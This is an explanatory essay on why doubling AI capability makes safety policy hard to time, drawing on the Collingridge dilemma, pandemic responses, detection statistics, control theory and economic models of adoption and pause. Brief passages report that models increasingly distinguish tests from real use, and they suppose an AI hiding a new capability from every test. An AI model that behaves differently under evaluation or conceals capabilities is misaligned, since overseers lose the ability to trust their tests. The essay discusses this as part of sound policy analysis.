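# Why exponential growth in AI capability makes safety responses hard to time

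## The dilemma and where the argument comes from

When a danger grows by repeated doubling and the protection against it takes years to build, the work has to start while the danger still looks small. Starting then looks alarmist, but waiting for plain harm may leave too little time. Around 2006, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, Michael Leavitt, advised a reporter in Wyoming to prepare for a flu pandemic by buying an extra can of tuna and keeping it under her bed, and the comedian Jay Leno joked about it. But in June 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, Leavitt's *Written Testimony* (2020) to a Senate committee reported that the country lacked the standby vaccine factories it needed because nobody had sustained the investment that began while he was secretary.

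Researchers, officials and company heads now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI).

### The argument in steps

1. A technology's capability grows by doubling, and the harm it could do grows with it.
2. Institutions respond slowly. The response lag, which is the time from the decision to act until the measure takes effect, can run to years for a statute.
3. Clear evidence of harm comes late. A weak system does little visible damage, and people need time to notice damage, trace its cause and agree on it.
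4. A measure that is to work in time must therefore begin before the clear evidence exists.
5. Beginning then is costly and hard to defend. The measure may aim at the wrong thing, or it may turn out to be a false alarm: a costly response to a danger that does not come, or comes much later than expected.
6. So decision-makers tend to wait, and their measures tend to arrive late.

If AI capability doubles every four months and a law takes effect two years after the decision to adopt it, capability will double six times in between.

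The conclusion depends on premises that can each fail. Growth can level off. Some responses are fast, such as when a company withdraws a product in a day. Some dangers first appear as small accidents, and some early measures require little money or effort. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about which of these exceptions applies.

One common proposal is to agree in advance on a trigger, an observable result that sets off a stated response. This lets people argue about what to do earlier, when less is at stake. But the response still takes time, so if the trigger fires only when the danger arrives, the response will be late by that amount of time.

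### Collingridge and the pacing problem

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the core of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line that Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* (2016) takes from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is the Collingridge dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the need is hard to foresee early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Change is harder later because the technology has become entrenched. Other technologies and habits have come to depend on it, so altering it means altering them too.

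Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can undo at little expense. In practice, this means keeping many alternatives open. The remedy gets less attention than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite him but engage much less with his work.

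Norway's law on self-driving vehicles partly applies Collingridge's remedy: the state permits trials first and will write permanent rules afterwards. *Driverless, not thoughtless?* (2026) objects that this sequence assumes people can settle how the vehicles function separately from what the vehicles are for. The article instead proposes "dual corrigibility", which means that a government should be able to correct its aims as well as its individual decisions.

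Fast growth creates a separate problem for the remedy, because whether a mistake comes to light "quickly" depends on how fast the technology is moving. A two-year trial may be quick enough for cars but too slow to be useful for a capability that doubles six times before the trial ends. Some steps also cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies.

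Lawyers have a similar idea called the pacing problem, a term associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant. It holds that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can follow. The technology-policy writer Adam Thierer, quoted in a later version of the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, sees the dilemma as merely a restatement of the pacing problem with an implicit solution, which is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young.

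The pacing problem, that lawmaking is too slow, is different from the problem of knowing what a law should say. A legislature that could pass a good law in a week would have solved the first problem but not the second. Collingridge's solution was to make decisions that remain workable if they turn out to be wrong, not to control technology pre-emptively. His advice applies to regulators as much as to engineers.

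### Sayings about pandemics

Leavitt supplied a memorable wording of the dilemma. The quotation is authentic, though it circulates in several versions. In a speech on 13 June 2007, published as *Remarks as Delivered at the Pandemic Influenza Leadership Forum*, Leavitt (2007) said that "everything we do before a pandemic will seem alarmist" and that everything "we do after a pandemic will seem inadequate." In his 2020 testimony he changed the second half to say that the earlier preparation will seem inadequate. In an opinion piece for Fox News he dropped the "seems" from that half.

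The remark would apply equally to an earthquake, since nothing in it concerns exponential growth. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, addressed that growth in a television interview on 15 March 2020, transcribed by Rev (2020): "if you think you're in line with the outbreak, you're already three weeks behind." On that view, a response has to look slightly excessive just to keep up. Saïd Business School's *What Covid-19 has taught us about exponential change* describes leaders acting too late and then overshooting. The saying that one reacts to an exponential either too early or too late has no established author.

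A response that works may also look wrong, because successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. This report calls this the prevention paradox, a term epidemiologists also use for a different idea, that a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each person in it. In Britain's first Covid-19 wave, for example, hospitalised cases rose from about 50 to more than 12,000 by 23 March 2020, according to *Exponential growth*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). Four more doublings at that rate would have brought more Covid admissions than the health service had beds. The country acted and the growth stopped, so the projected shortage of beds never happened.

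The paradox is easy to abuse, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether a measure worked or was needless. Telling the two apart requires a comparison, such as with a similar place that did not act. Leavitt's own programme shows how hard this can be. He was preparing for the H5N1 bird flu, which had not caused a pandemic by the time of his testimony. A different virus then exposed gaps in the preparations. Congress had provided $5.6 billion of the $7.1 billion that President Bush requested in 2005, but after the initial support for construction, the manufacturers paid for all the upkeep, and several of the factories changed owners.

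### The dilemma in AI policy

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The first edition, published in January 2025, already used the term. By October 2025 the report's team had issued an interim update because, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

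The word "entrench" extends Collingridge's worry to the law, since a bad rule can become hard to change just as a bad technology can. Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to expect the evidence to get worse in one respect. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The report recommends no particular policy and so does not resolve the dilemma.

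In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the same dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that people who followed the trend expected AI to reshape policy as thoroughly as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics, while people who looked only at current products saw something like a new consumer app. He conceded to the second group that the radical effects had not appeared and nobody knew what shape they would take, so the right policies would have been hard to design even if the will had existed.

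Anthropic therefore spent 2025 asking for transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. That evidence could later support better-targeted rules. Amodei's best argument for this restraint comes from his own company's voluntary safety policy. He reports that when Anthropic wrote rigid requirements for future models, the likely result was that requirements of little importance took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks were left out. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

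By mid-2026 he thought the risks had become clear, mainly because of what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. He now wants mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants government to have the power to block the release of models that fail. He says stronger measures should wait until dangers emerge that would justify them.

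These dates are awkward for Amodei, who also worries that policymakers' early moves are at least a year out of step with the technology. If so, work on binding rules should have begun by 2025, when Anthropic was asking only for transparency. He could answer that the transparency laws were meant to shorten the later response, and he does describe them as a way to "tee up a fast reaction". But waiting for undeniable evidence and then starting a process that can take Congress several years is the danger described in the step-by-step argument. His plan for the next class of dangers follows the same sequence, except that he wants the groundwork for a faster response laid now.

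Amodei also has a financial interest in the rules. Anthropic sells the kind of model they would govern, and costly testing may burden smaller rivals more than a large company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation. The accusation does not affect the logic of the argument, which Bengio and colleagues set out without a product to sell, but it is relevant to Amodei's timing. His judgement that the evidence was too thin in 2025 and sufficient in 2026 relies heavily on his own company's experience and model.

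### Three claims that are often run together

People who invoke the dilemma may mean that the right moment to respond is hard to identify, that any moment will look wrong to observers, or that no moment is right, and each claim needs different evidence.

The right moment to act is hard to recognize. Paul Biddinger, an emergency-preparedness physician at Harvard, warned in Hot Air's *How the world can avoid screwing up the response to COVID-19 again* (2020) that anyone who waits for big numbers will be too late. But small numbers are ambiguous. An outbreak that grows from two cases to six and then 18 may reach thousands or die out. With AI, people disagree about whether there will be a warning at all. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, acknowledged that his position assumes there will be a clear sign before it is too late. If Anyone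 Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* argues instead that quite possibly nobody will know the timing until governments can no longer do anything about it.

Observers can criticize the same decision as both an overreaction and too late, whether or not it was right. In mid-March 2020, Fauci said he would be glad to hear people call the new restrictions an overreaction. In slides hosted by NISS (2020), the epidemiologists Nicholas and Britta Jewell later estimated that starting full mitigation on 2 March instead of 16 March would have prevented 90% of first-wave US deaths, but cautioned that some of those deaths might only have been postponed. A false alarm also makes later warnings less credible. "If you cry wolf too often, people will never pay attention," the epidemiologist Mark Wilson said in an article carried by the magazine Hep.

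There can still be a right time to act. Suppose that each month a measure is in force before the danger arrives does harm *c*, and each month it is missing after the danger arrives does harm *h*. The expected harm is lowest if the measure takes effect on the date by which the danger has arrived with probability *c* / (*c* + *h*). If a late month does nine times as much harm as an early one, the measure should be in force by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the danger has already arrived. The decision has to be made a full response lag before that date.

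Nine times out of ten, then, observers will see a rule in force and no danger, and they will call the rule premature, even though its date was the best anyone could have chosen with the same information. This calculation is crude. The best date is earlier if the harm itself grows exponentially, because later months of delay do more damage, and it is later if waiting offers a chance to learn something. If the danger has less than a one-in-ten chance of ever arriving, the best choice is never to act, though that is also a judgment a person can get right or wrong.

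The calculation also assumes the response is a single act on a single day, which is rarely true. A government can build up its capacity to respond first and decide on restrictions later. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further, arguing in *Enough about AI timelines* that an intervention is probably a poor one to work on if every new forecast would change the case for it. She is right that a measure that does well across a wide range of dates doesn't need perfect timing. But her own example, an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, is among the most burdensome measures anyone proposes. It may do well whether the danger comes in three years or ten, though it would do much less well if the danger never comes.

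## How doubling shortens the time available to respond

Under steady doubling, a response lag that looks modest on the calendar can be very large in terms of capability.

### Growth during the response

If capability doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months to take effect, capability multiplies by 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime. For the response to take effect just as capability reaches the dangerous level, work must start when capability is at 1/2^(*L*/*d*) of that level. If a law takes 24 months and capability doubles every four, the factor is 2^6, or 64, so legislators have to begin when the system has less than 2% of the capability that worries them.

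Safety responses would be much easier to time if capability grew linearly. A capability that rises in equal monthly steps from zero to the dangerous level over ten years is already at 80% of that level when 24 months remain.

The table gives the share of the dangerous level at which a response must start.

| Response lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 91% |
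| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| 36 months | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The difficulty of timing a response depends on *L*/*d*, the ratio of the response lag to the doubling time. Exponential growth alone doesn't make timing hard. Savings that double every 24 years grow exponentially, yet a two-year response could start when they reached 94% of the level of concern. A company that can withdraw a product within a month can also time its response fairly easily, even with a four-month doubling time. Shortening the lag by one doubling time doubles the level at which the response can start. If capability doubles every four months, a legislature that cuts four months from a two-year lag by drafting its law in advance can start at 3.1% of the level of concern instead of 1.6%.

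The control engineer Francesco Casella published a version of this calculation for epidemics in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (2020). He modelled a government that imposes a lockdown once active Covid-19 cases reach a chosen number. Reported cases keep rising for days afterwards, because most people take a test only after they develop symptoms and laboratories need time to report results. In his model, active cases in Italy's first wave peaked at eight times their level on the day of the lockdown, and in France at ten times. About 4% of Italy's active cases needed intensive care, so the beds would run out at 25 active cases per bed. Because cases would still grow eightfold after the lockdown began, it would have to begin at about three active cases per bed.

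Those factors are larger than the doubling formula alone would give. Italian cases were doubling every 5.2 days shortly before the lockdown, so a nine-day measurement delay yields a factor of only 3.3. Much of the rest arose because patients stayed ill for about a month, so active cases kept rising after new cases had begun to fall. Responses to harms that persist in this way need to start even earlier.

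### Time left once the danger is visible

Suppose that nobody can see a danger until capability reaches 1% of the dangerous level. About 6.6 doublings then remain, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. They take 27 months if capability doubles every four months and 47 months if it doubles every seven. If a response takes 24 months, people have about 3 months in the first case and 23 months in the second to notice the danger, argue about it, wait for more evidence and decide. Doubling every four months instead of every seven is less than twice as fast, but it cuts the time for deliberation by almost 90%.

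Nobody knows exactly what level of capability is dangerous. Fast growth has a small advantage here, because an error in estimating that level shifts the date by less time. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months if capability doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. If the true level is ten times higher than expected, a rule timed to the estimate takes effect 13 months too early instead of 23.

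Overestimating the dangerous level does more damage. If the true level is only a tenth of the estimate, just 3.3 doublings remain when the danger becomes visible. At the seven-month pace, the 24-month law takes effect less than a month late. At the four-month pace, it is almost 11 months late, and capability has by then reached more than six times the true dangerous level. Faster growth reduces the error in the date, but the law still takes 24 months.

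Planning for the lower estimate is possible, but it requires starting very early. At the nine-to-one ratio of harms used earlier, a 10% chance that the danger has arrived justifies having the measure in force. Suppose people see a 10% chance that the dangerous level is a tenth of their central estimate or lower. If capability grows 64-fold before a law takes effect, work on the law has to begin when capability is at 1/640 of the central estimate, and very little will be visible by then.

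### Why the curve has no "knee"

An exponential curve has no moment when it turns sharply upwards, so waiting for one cannot help time a safety response. Each value is double the value one doubling time earlier, so any stretch of the curve, drawn at half the vertical scale, looks identical to the stretch one doubling time before it.

If a quantity doubles every four months, the last 16 months of growth fill 94% of the height of a chart that ends today, and everything earlier lies close to the horizontal axis. A year from now, the updated chart will look the same, but today's level will be at an eighth of its height. The curve will seem to turn upward just before the present whenever someone looks at it, so watching for the upturn doesn't help them choose when to respond.

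In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for writing of a "knee" in the growth of technology. Modis noted that an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and that the apparent knee on an ordinary chart moves when the vertical scale changes. Kevin Kelly had made a similar complaint on his blog, The Technium, writing that the point at which growth seems to shoot towards infinity will always be "just about now".

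Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the curve looks identical throughout but argued that its consequences differ along the way. A network that grows from 10 million nodes to 80 million changes the world far more than it did in its early doublings. This is a fair reply, and it gives a reason to look for a level at which the effects change in kind. But finding that level requires knowing what a system can do and who is exposed to it, which the shape of the curve doesn't show.

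### Waiting for a reliable signal

Someone therefore has to detect the danger in noisy data, and a cautious observer will want to be sure before raising an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. The overview *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes the aim as recognising a change in a process from as few observations as possible, while keeping the risk of a false detection tolerable. A false detection is narrower than a false alarm in policy, because it means only that the monitor signals a change that has not happened, whether or not anyone then acts.

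The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page devised. It keeps a running total that rises when an observation fits the changed process better than the old one and falls when the old process fits better, though never below zero. The monitor signals a change when the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false detections but takes longer to detect a real change.

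Suppose the average of a measurement rises by one standard deviation, the usual unit of its random scatter. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best procedure subtracts half the expected rise from each observation before adding it to a running total. The statistical software company SigmaXL calculates that, with a threshold of five standard deviations, this procedure on average gives one false detection every 465 observations and detects the real rise after 10.4.

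Gary Lorden worked out the general relation in 1971, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. If false detections come γ observations apart on average, the shortest achievable average delay, taking the worst case, is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / *D*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *D* is the average evidence that each observation supplies after the change. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The approximation improves as false detections become rarer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it as a budget: the monitor must gather ln γ units of evidence before it signals, and each observation brings in *D* units. That paper applies the method to a language model that begins to make things up. There *D* is about 3.5, so if one false detection per 100 tokens (fragments of words) is acceptable, the shortest possible delay is about 1.3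 tokens.

For the rise of one standard deviation, *D* is only 0.5, so the formula gives ln 465 / 0.5, or about 12 observations, close to the calculated 10.4. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that fainter changes take longer to find. A change cannot be detected at all if the data follow the same distribution before and after it, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that *D* is then zero. An AI model that concealed a new capability in every test would be one example, though it is not from the paper.

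In Lorden's formula, the detection delay rises with the logarithm of γ, so making false detections ten times rarer adds only ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6, observations. Exponential growth removes much of this advantage. Capability rises exponentially with the delay, so capability at detection rises as a power of γ. If the observations are monthly and capability doubles every four months, the extra 4.6 months multiply capability by 2.2. The response lag adds to the detection delay. If it takes 10.4 months to detect the change and 24 months to pass a law, capability multiplies almost 400-fold between the change and the day the law takes effect. The detection figures are illustrative and don't come from an AI monitoring programme.

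Minimising the average delay is also a poor goal when harm grows exponentially. A monitor that always takes 12 months has the same average delay as one that takes 2 months half the time and 22 months the other half. But if capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during the first monitor's delay and an average of 23-fold during the second's, with nearly all of that average coming from the 22-month delays.

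Vincent Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced the usual linear penalty for delay with an exponential one and derived the best stopping rules. He found that ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with the best test under this penalty. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, solved a continuous-time version in which the observer also has some idea of how often changes occur. The best rule for this version weights each possible starting date by the growth since then, so a change that may have begun long ago counts for more than it would under a linear penalty.

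A monitor can also start with its running total halfway to the threshold. In SigmaXL's example, this cuts the detection time from 10.4 observations to 6.4, but makes false detections slightly more frequent, at one every 430 observations instead of one every 465. Detection is faster only if the change is already present when monitoring begins, which is reasonable to suspect for a technology that nobody has been measuring.

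### Steering with a delay

Some policies need more than one well-timed decision. Pacing, for instance, could mean tightening and loosening limits as new results come in. Control engineers have long known that delay limits how well an unstable process can be steered this way.

Balancing a broomstick on the palm is the standard example. Any tilt grows exponentially, and the hand can correct it only after the eye and nerves have reacted. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it is harder to balance, and a very short one cannot be balanced. Gunter Stein's lecture to control engineers, *Respect the Unstable* (1989), drew attention to such limits, which no better controller design can remove.

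*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives the limit for balancing a stick. If a deviation grows at rate *p* and the correction arrives after a delay τ, measurement errors grow by a factor of at least *e*^(*p*τ) in the worst case, whatever the controller does. A doubling time *d* corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2 / *d*, so with a delay of *L* the bound is 2^(*L*/*d*), the same factor as before. The factors match because a controller that acts late has to predict where the process will be when its correction arrives, and an error in its starting measurement grows by that factor over the delay.

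Stein (2003) described how the designers of the experimental X-29 aeroplane ran into a limit of this kind. At some speeds, the aircraft was so unstable that a small pitching movement would double in about 0.12 seconds. Several teams looked for a controller that would meet the usual military safety margins, but none found one, because the aircraft's structure and computers could not respond fast enough. The X-29 flew under a special exemption.

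Engineers try to stay well clear of such cases. In a stick-balancing example in *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) requires the growth rate times the delay to stay below 0.33, so the delay must be less than about half the doubling time. A person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds then needs a stick longer than half a metre. For epidemics, Casella requires a shorter delay, under a quarter of the doubling time. In early 2020 the actual delay was about twice the doubling time. He concluded that governments would probably fail to hold cases at a chosen level by continually adjusting restrictions, but that a strong lockdown could work if imposed early. He acknowledged that no theorem extends his result from the linear controllers he analysed to every possible policy. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) found a related limit in another model, where control became unstable once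 the feedback delay was too long relative to how long people stay infectious.

These engineers were not writing about AI, and managing AI progress differs from balancing a stick, so their requirements serve only as an illustration here. With a four-month doubling time, regulators would have about four weeks to measure, decide and act under Casella's requirement, or about two months under Åström's. A developer that controls its own training runs might manage that, but a legislature could not. A statute would therefore have to set a strong rule early or assign adjustments to a body that can act within weeks.

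### What the arithmetic assumes

The factor 2^(*L*/*d*) is exact, but it applies only under several conditions. One is that there is a known measure on which "half as capable" means something. The time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, is such a measure. If a danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, roughly a working month, then 1/64 of the dangerous level would be a task of two and a half hours. The share of questions that a model answers correctly is a worse measure, because it cannot go above 100% and a doubling from 40% to 80% may mean something quite different from a doubling from 1% to 2%.

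Timing a response also requires knowing roughly where the dangerous level lies and how fast capability is growing. A tenfold mistake about the level always shifts the expected arrival of danger by 3.3 doublings. A mistake about the doubling time affects every doubling that remains, so it matters most when the danger is still far off. If legislators believe that capability doubles every seven months, they will start work on a law that takes 24 months when capability reaches 9.3% of the dangerous level. If capability really doubles every four months, the law will take effect ten months late, with capability at almost six times the dangerous level. This kind of mistake is realistic for AI, because researchers dispute the doubling time and estimates depend on the measure used.

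The doubling argument also depends on steady growth. Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling for AI capability is below the dangerous level, the safety response will have been unnecessary. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that the curves will flatten but expects this to happen too late to matter.

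The data are unlikely to settle that dispute in time. By Modis's calculation, the exponential runs 15% above the simplest S-curve only when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling. When capability is at 1.6% of the dangerous level, which is when legislators need to start, the two curves would differ by only about 1.6% even if the ceiling were exactly at the dangerous level. Ordinary measurement noise could easily hide a gap that small. Legislators would need some other reason to expect a ceiling, such as a shortage of a necessary input.

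Finally, the formula requires harm to rise with the measure, and the result depends on how it rises. A 64-fold increase in capability multiplies harm by 4,096 if harm grows with the square of capability, but only by eight if it grows with the square root. Harm may also depend mostly on how many people use a system, in which case it will follow the pace of adoption. The formula should use the doubling time for harm, but people tend to use the one for capability because they can measure it before any harm has occurred.

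## Economic models of waiting, acting early and slowing down

The doubling arithmetic gives the latest date on which a response can start in time, but it doesn't show whether starting early is worthwhile when the danger may not exist. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, at first for land and natural resources and lately for AI. Their AI models give sharply different results. In one, faster progress calls for slower adoption, while in another, society should usually adopt AI faster to find the harms sooner. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how people learn of a danger and what they can undo afterwards.

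### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, considered land that a government could develop or leave wild. Development is hard to undo, but a government that waits can still develop the land later. They showed that if better information is coming, the loss of that later choice counts against developing now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year under the name "irreversibility effect". Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone building a factory should sometimes wait even if the factory looks profitable today, because demand may collapse before it opens.

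This reasoning seems to support caution about new technology, but it also supports holding off on any law that would be hard to undo.

In a simple example, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a government allows or restricts it in each of two periods. Allowing it brings a gain of 10 per period if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Restricting it brings no gain or loss. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous. Allowing it for one period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a government that considered only the current period would allow it. The table gives the expected total over both periods.

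| What the government can undo after the first period | Allow first | Restrict first |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction but not the harm | 4 | 8 |
| The harm but not the restriction | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |

With the same odds and stakes, the government does better to restrict first if the harm is permanent and to allow first if the restriction is permanent. If the harm is permanent, a dangerous technology does damage in both periods once allowed, so allowing first yields 20 with 80% probability and −60 with 20%, or 4 on average. Restricting first gives up the first period's gains, but the government can lift the restriction if the technology proves safe, which is worth 8 on average. If the restriction is permanent, restricting first yields nothing. Allowing first then yields 20 with 80% probability and −30 with 20%, or 10 on average, because the government can stop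 a dangerous technology after one bad period.

Growth makes the choice matter more, whichever first move is better. If the stakes double every four months and the periods are a year apart, everything in the second period counts eight times as much. Restricting first then wins by 46 instead of 4 when only the restriction can be reversed, and allowing first wins by 66 instead of 10 when only the harm can be reversed. Exponential growth raises the value of whichever option the first move would destroy, so it doesn't favour caution by itself.

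### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman modelled an economy in which many sectors can each adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may prove harmful. Society learns about the risk over time, and some sectors may be unable to switch back once harm appears. The best adoption path for society is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

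The two-period example shows how this can happen. When the government can undo the restriction but not the harm, restricting first gives up the first period's value of 2 but avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second period (20% of 30). If the technology becomes eight times as productive and eight times as harmful, the expected loss rises to 48, while the value given up in the first period stays at 2.

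The result depends on harm growing as fast as productivity. If the second period's loss stayed at 30 while the gains grew eightfold, restricting first would be better by only 4, the same as without growth. Proportional harm is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that writes better code may also write better attacks. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* mentions, among other problems, lawyers who cite fake cases. Proportional harm is less plausible there, because better models may invent fewer cases.

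Unregulated firms choose the wrong pace because they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz describes their preferred policy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

### Learning by using the technology

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption by letting regulators learn about harms from real-world use, so delaying adoption also delays that knowledge. Faster adoption is then generally better for society, because people discover the harms and react to them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

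The result in the two-period example also reverses if people learn only by using the technology. A government that restricts it in the first period enters the second knowing nothing new, and its best option is then to allow the technology for an expected gain of 2. Allowing it from the start is worth 4, even though the harm is permanent.

Gans also argues that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation. He cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability law became possible. An early rule can therefore have this effect before it comes into force, and perhaps even if it never does.

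His argument works best for small, frequent harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects good candidates. A company can observe thousands of the tool's decisions and correct it. When a harm comes rarely and all at once, people learn very little about it before it happens.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. The firm and a regulator both learn more as the scale rises and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks, either because it captures more of the gains or because other people suffer more of the harm.

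They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know or want. The regulator caps the scale for each period and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. The firm can scale up to the cap untaxed but cannot exceed it. This works because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. If the firm stops short of the cap, it has probably learned something that would make the regulator stop too, and if it becomes too optimistic, the cap limits how far it can go.

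The regulator also has no reason to abandon the adaptive speed limit later. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy has both this property and the guarantee.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had already described the worst case without a hard limit, which it calls "weak optimism". When a technology's harms are rare and extreme, the firm grows steadily more confident as long as no disaster occurs, and it keeps expanding even after a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

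A few years without a disaster can be weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen only to 13%. If use doubled every year in the meantime, a disaster would now do 32 times as much damage, and the expected harm would be about 20 times as large as at the start, despite the reassuring evidence. This is a serious problem for a policy of learning by use, at least where the harms are rare and severe.

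Another way to learn is to test a system before its release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who decides whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or must first go through a sandbox, which is a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator either releases or withdraws the algorithm. In this model, the approach achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot observe what risks the developers expect. The approach depends on the trial showing how the algorithm will behave after release, which is less reliable if, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

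In all these models, delay is useful because it gives people time to learn whether the technology is dangerous. Delay can also give them time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when their model includes this second benefit, which is the main reason for delay in the models that follow.

### What a pause costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of AI against the deaths that occur while people wait for it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for separate work, though he says they matter to an overall judgement.

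Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This threshold depends heavily on the promised cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%.

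Waiting is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk quickly enough. With 40 years of life expectancy, each person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year delay. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of work removes two percentage points of risk. But deaths during that year lower the average chance of survival by about two points, since those people would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch today. These effects nearly cancel, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the first year of work removes five points of risk, while deaths during the delay lower the chance of survival by little more than one point, and the best delay is 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

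The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them, whereas before then they can study only its predecessors. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes available. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause begins when AGI arrives and lasts about nine months. If the decision-maker could also speed up the work before AGI, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

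Tests improve the plan further. If each test gives some information about how dangerous the system is, the decision-maker should decide in advance how to respond to the results instead of choosing a launch date. In the same five-year scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

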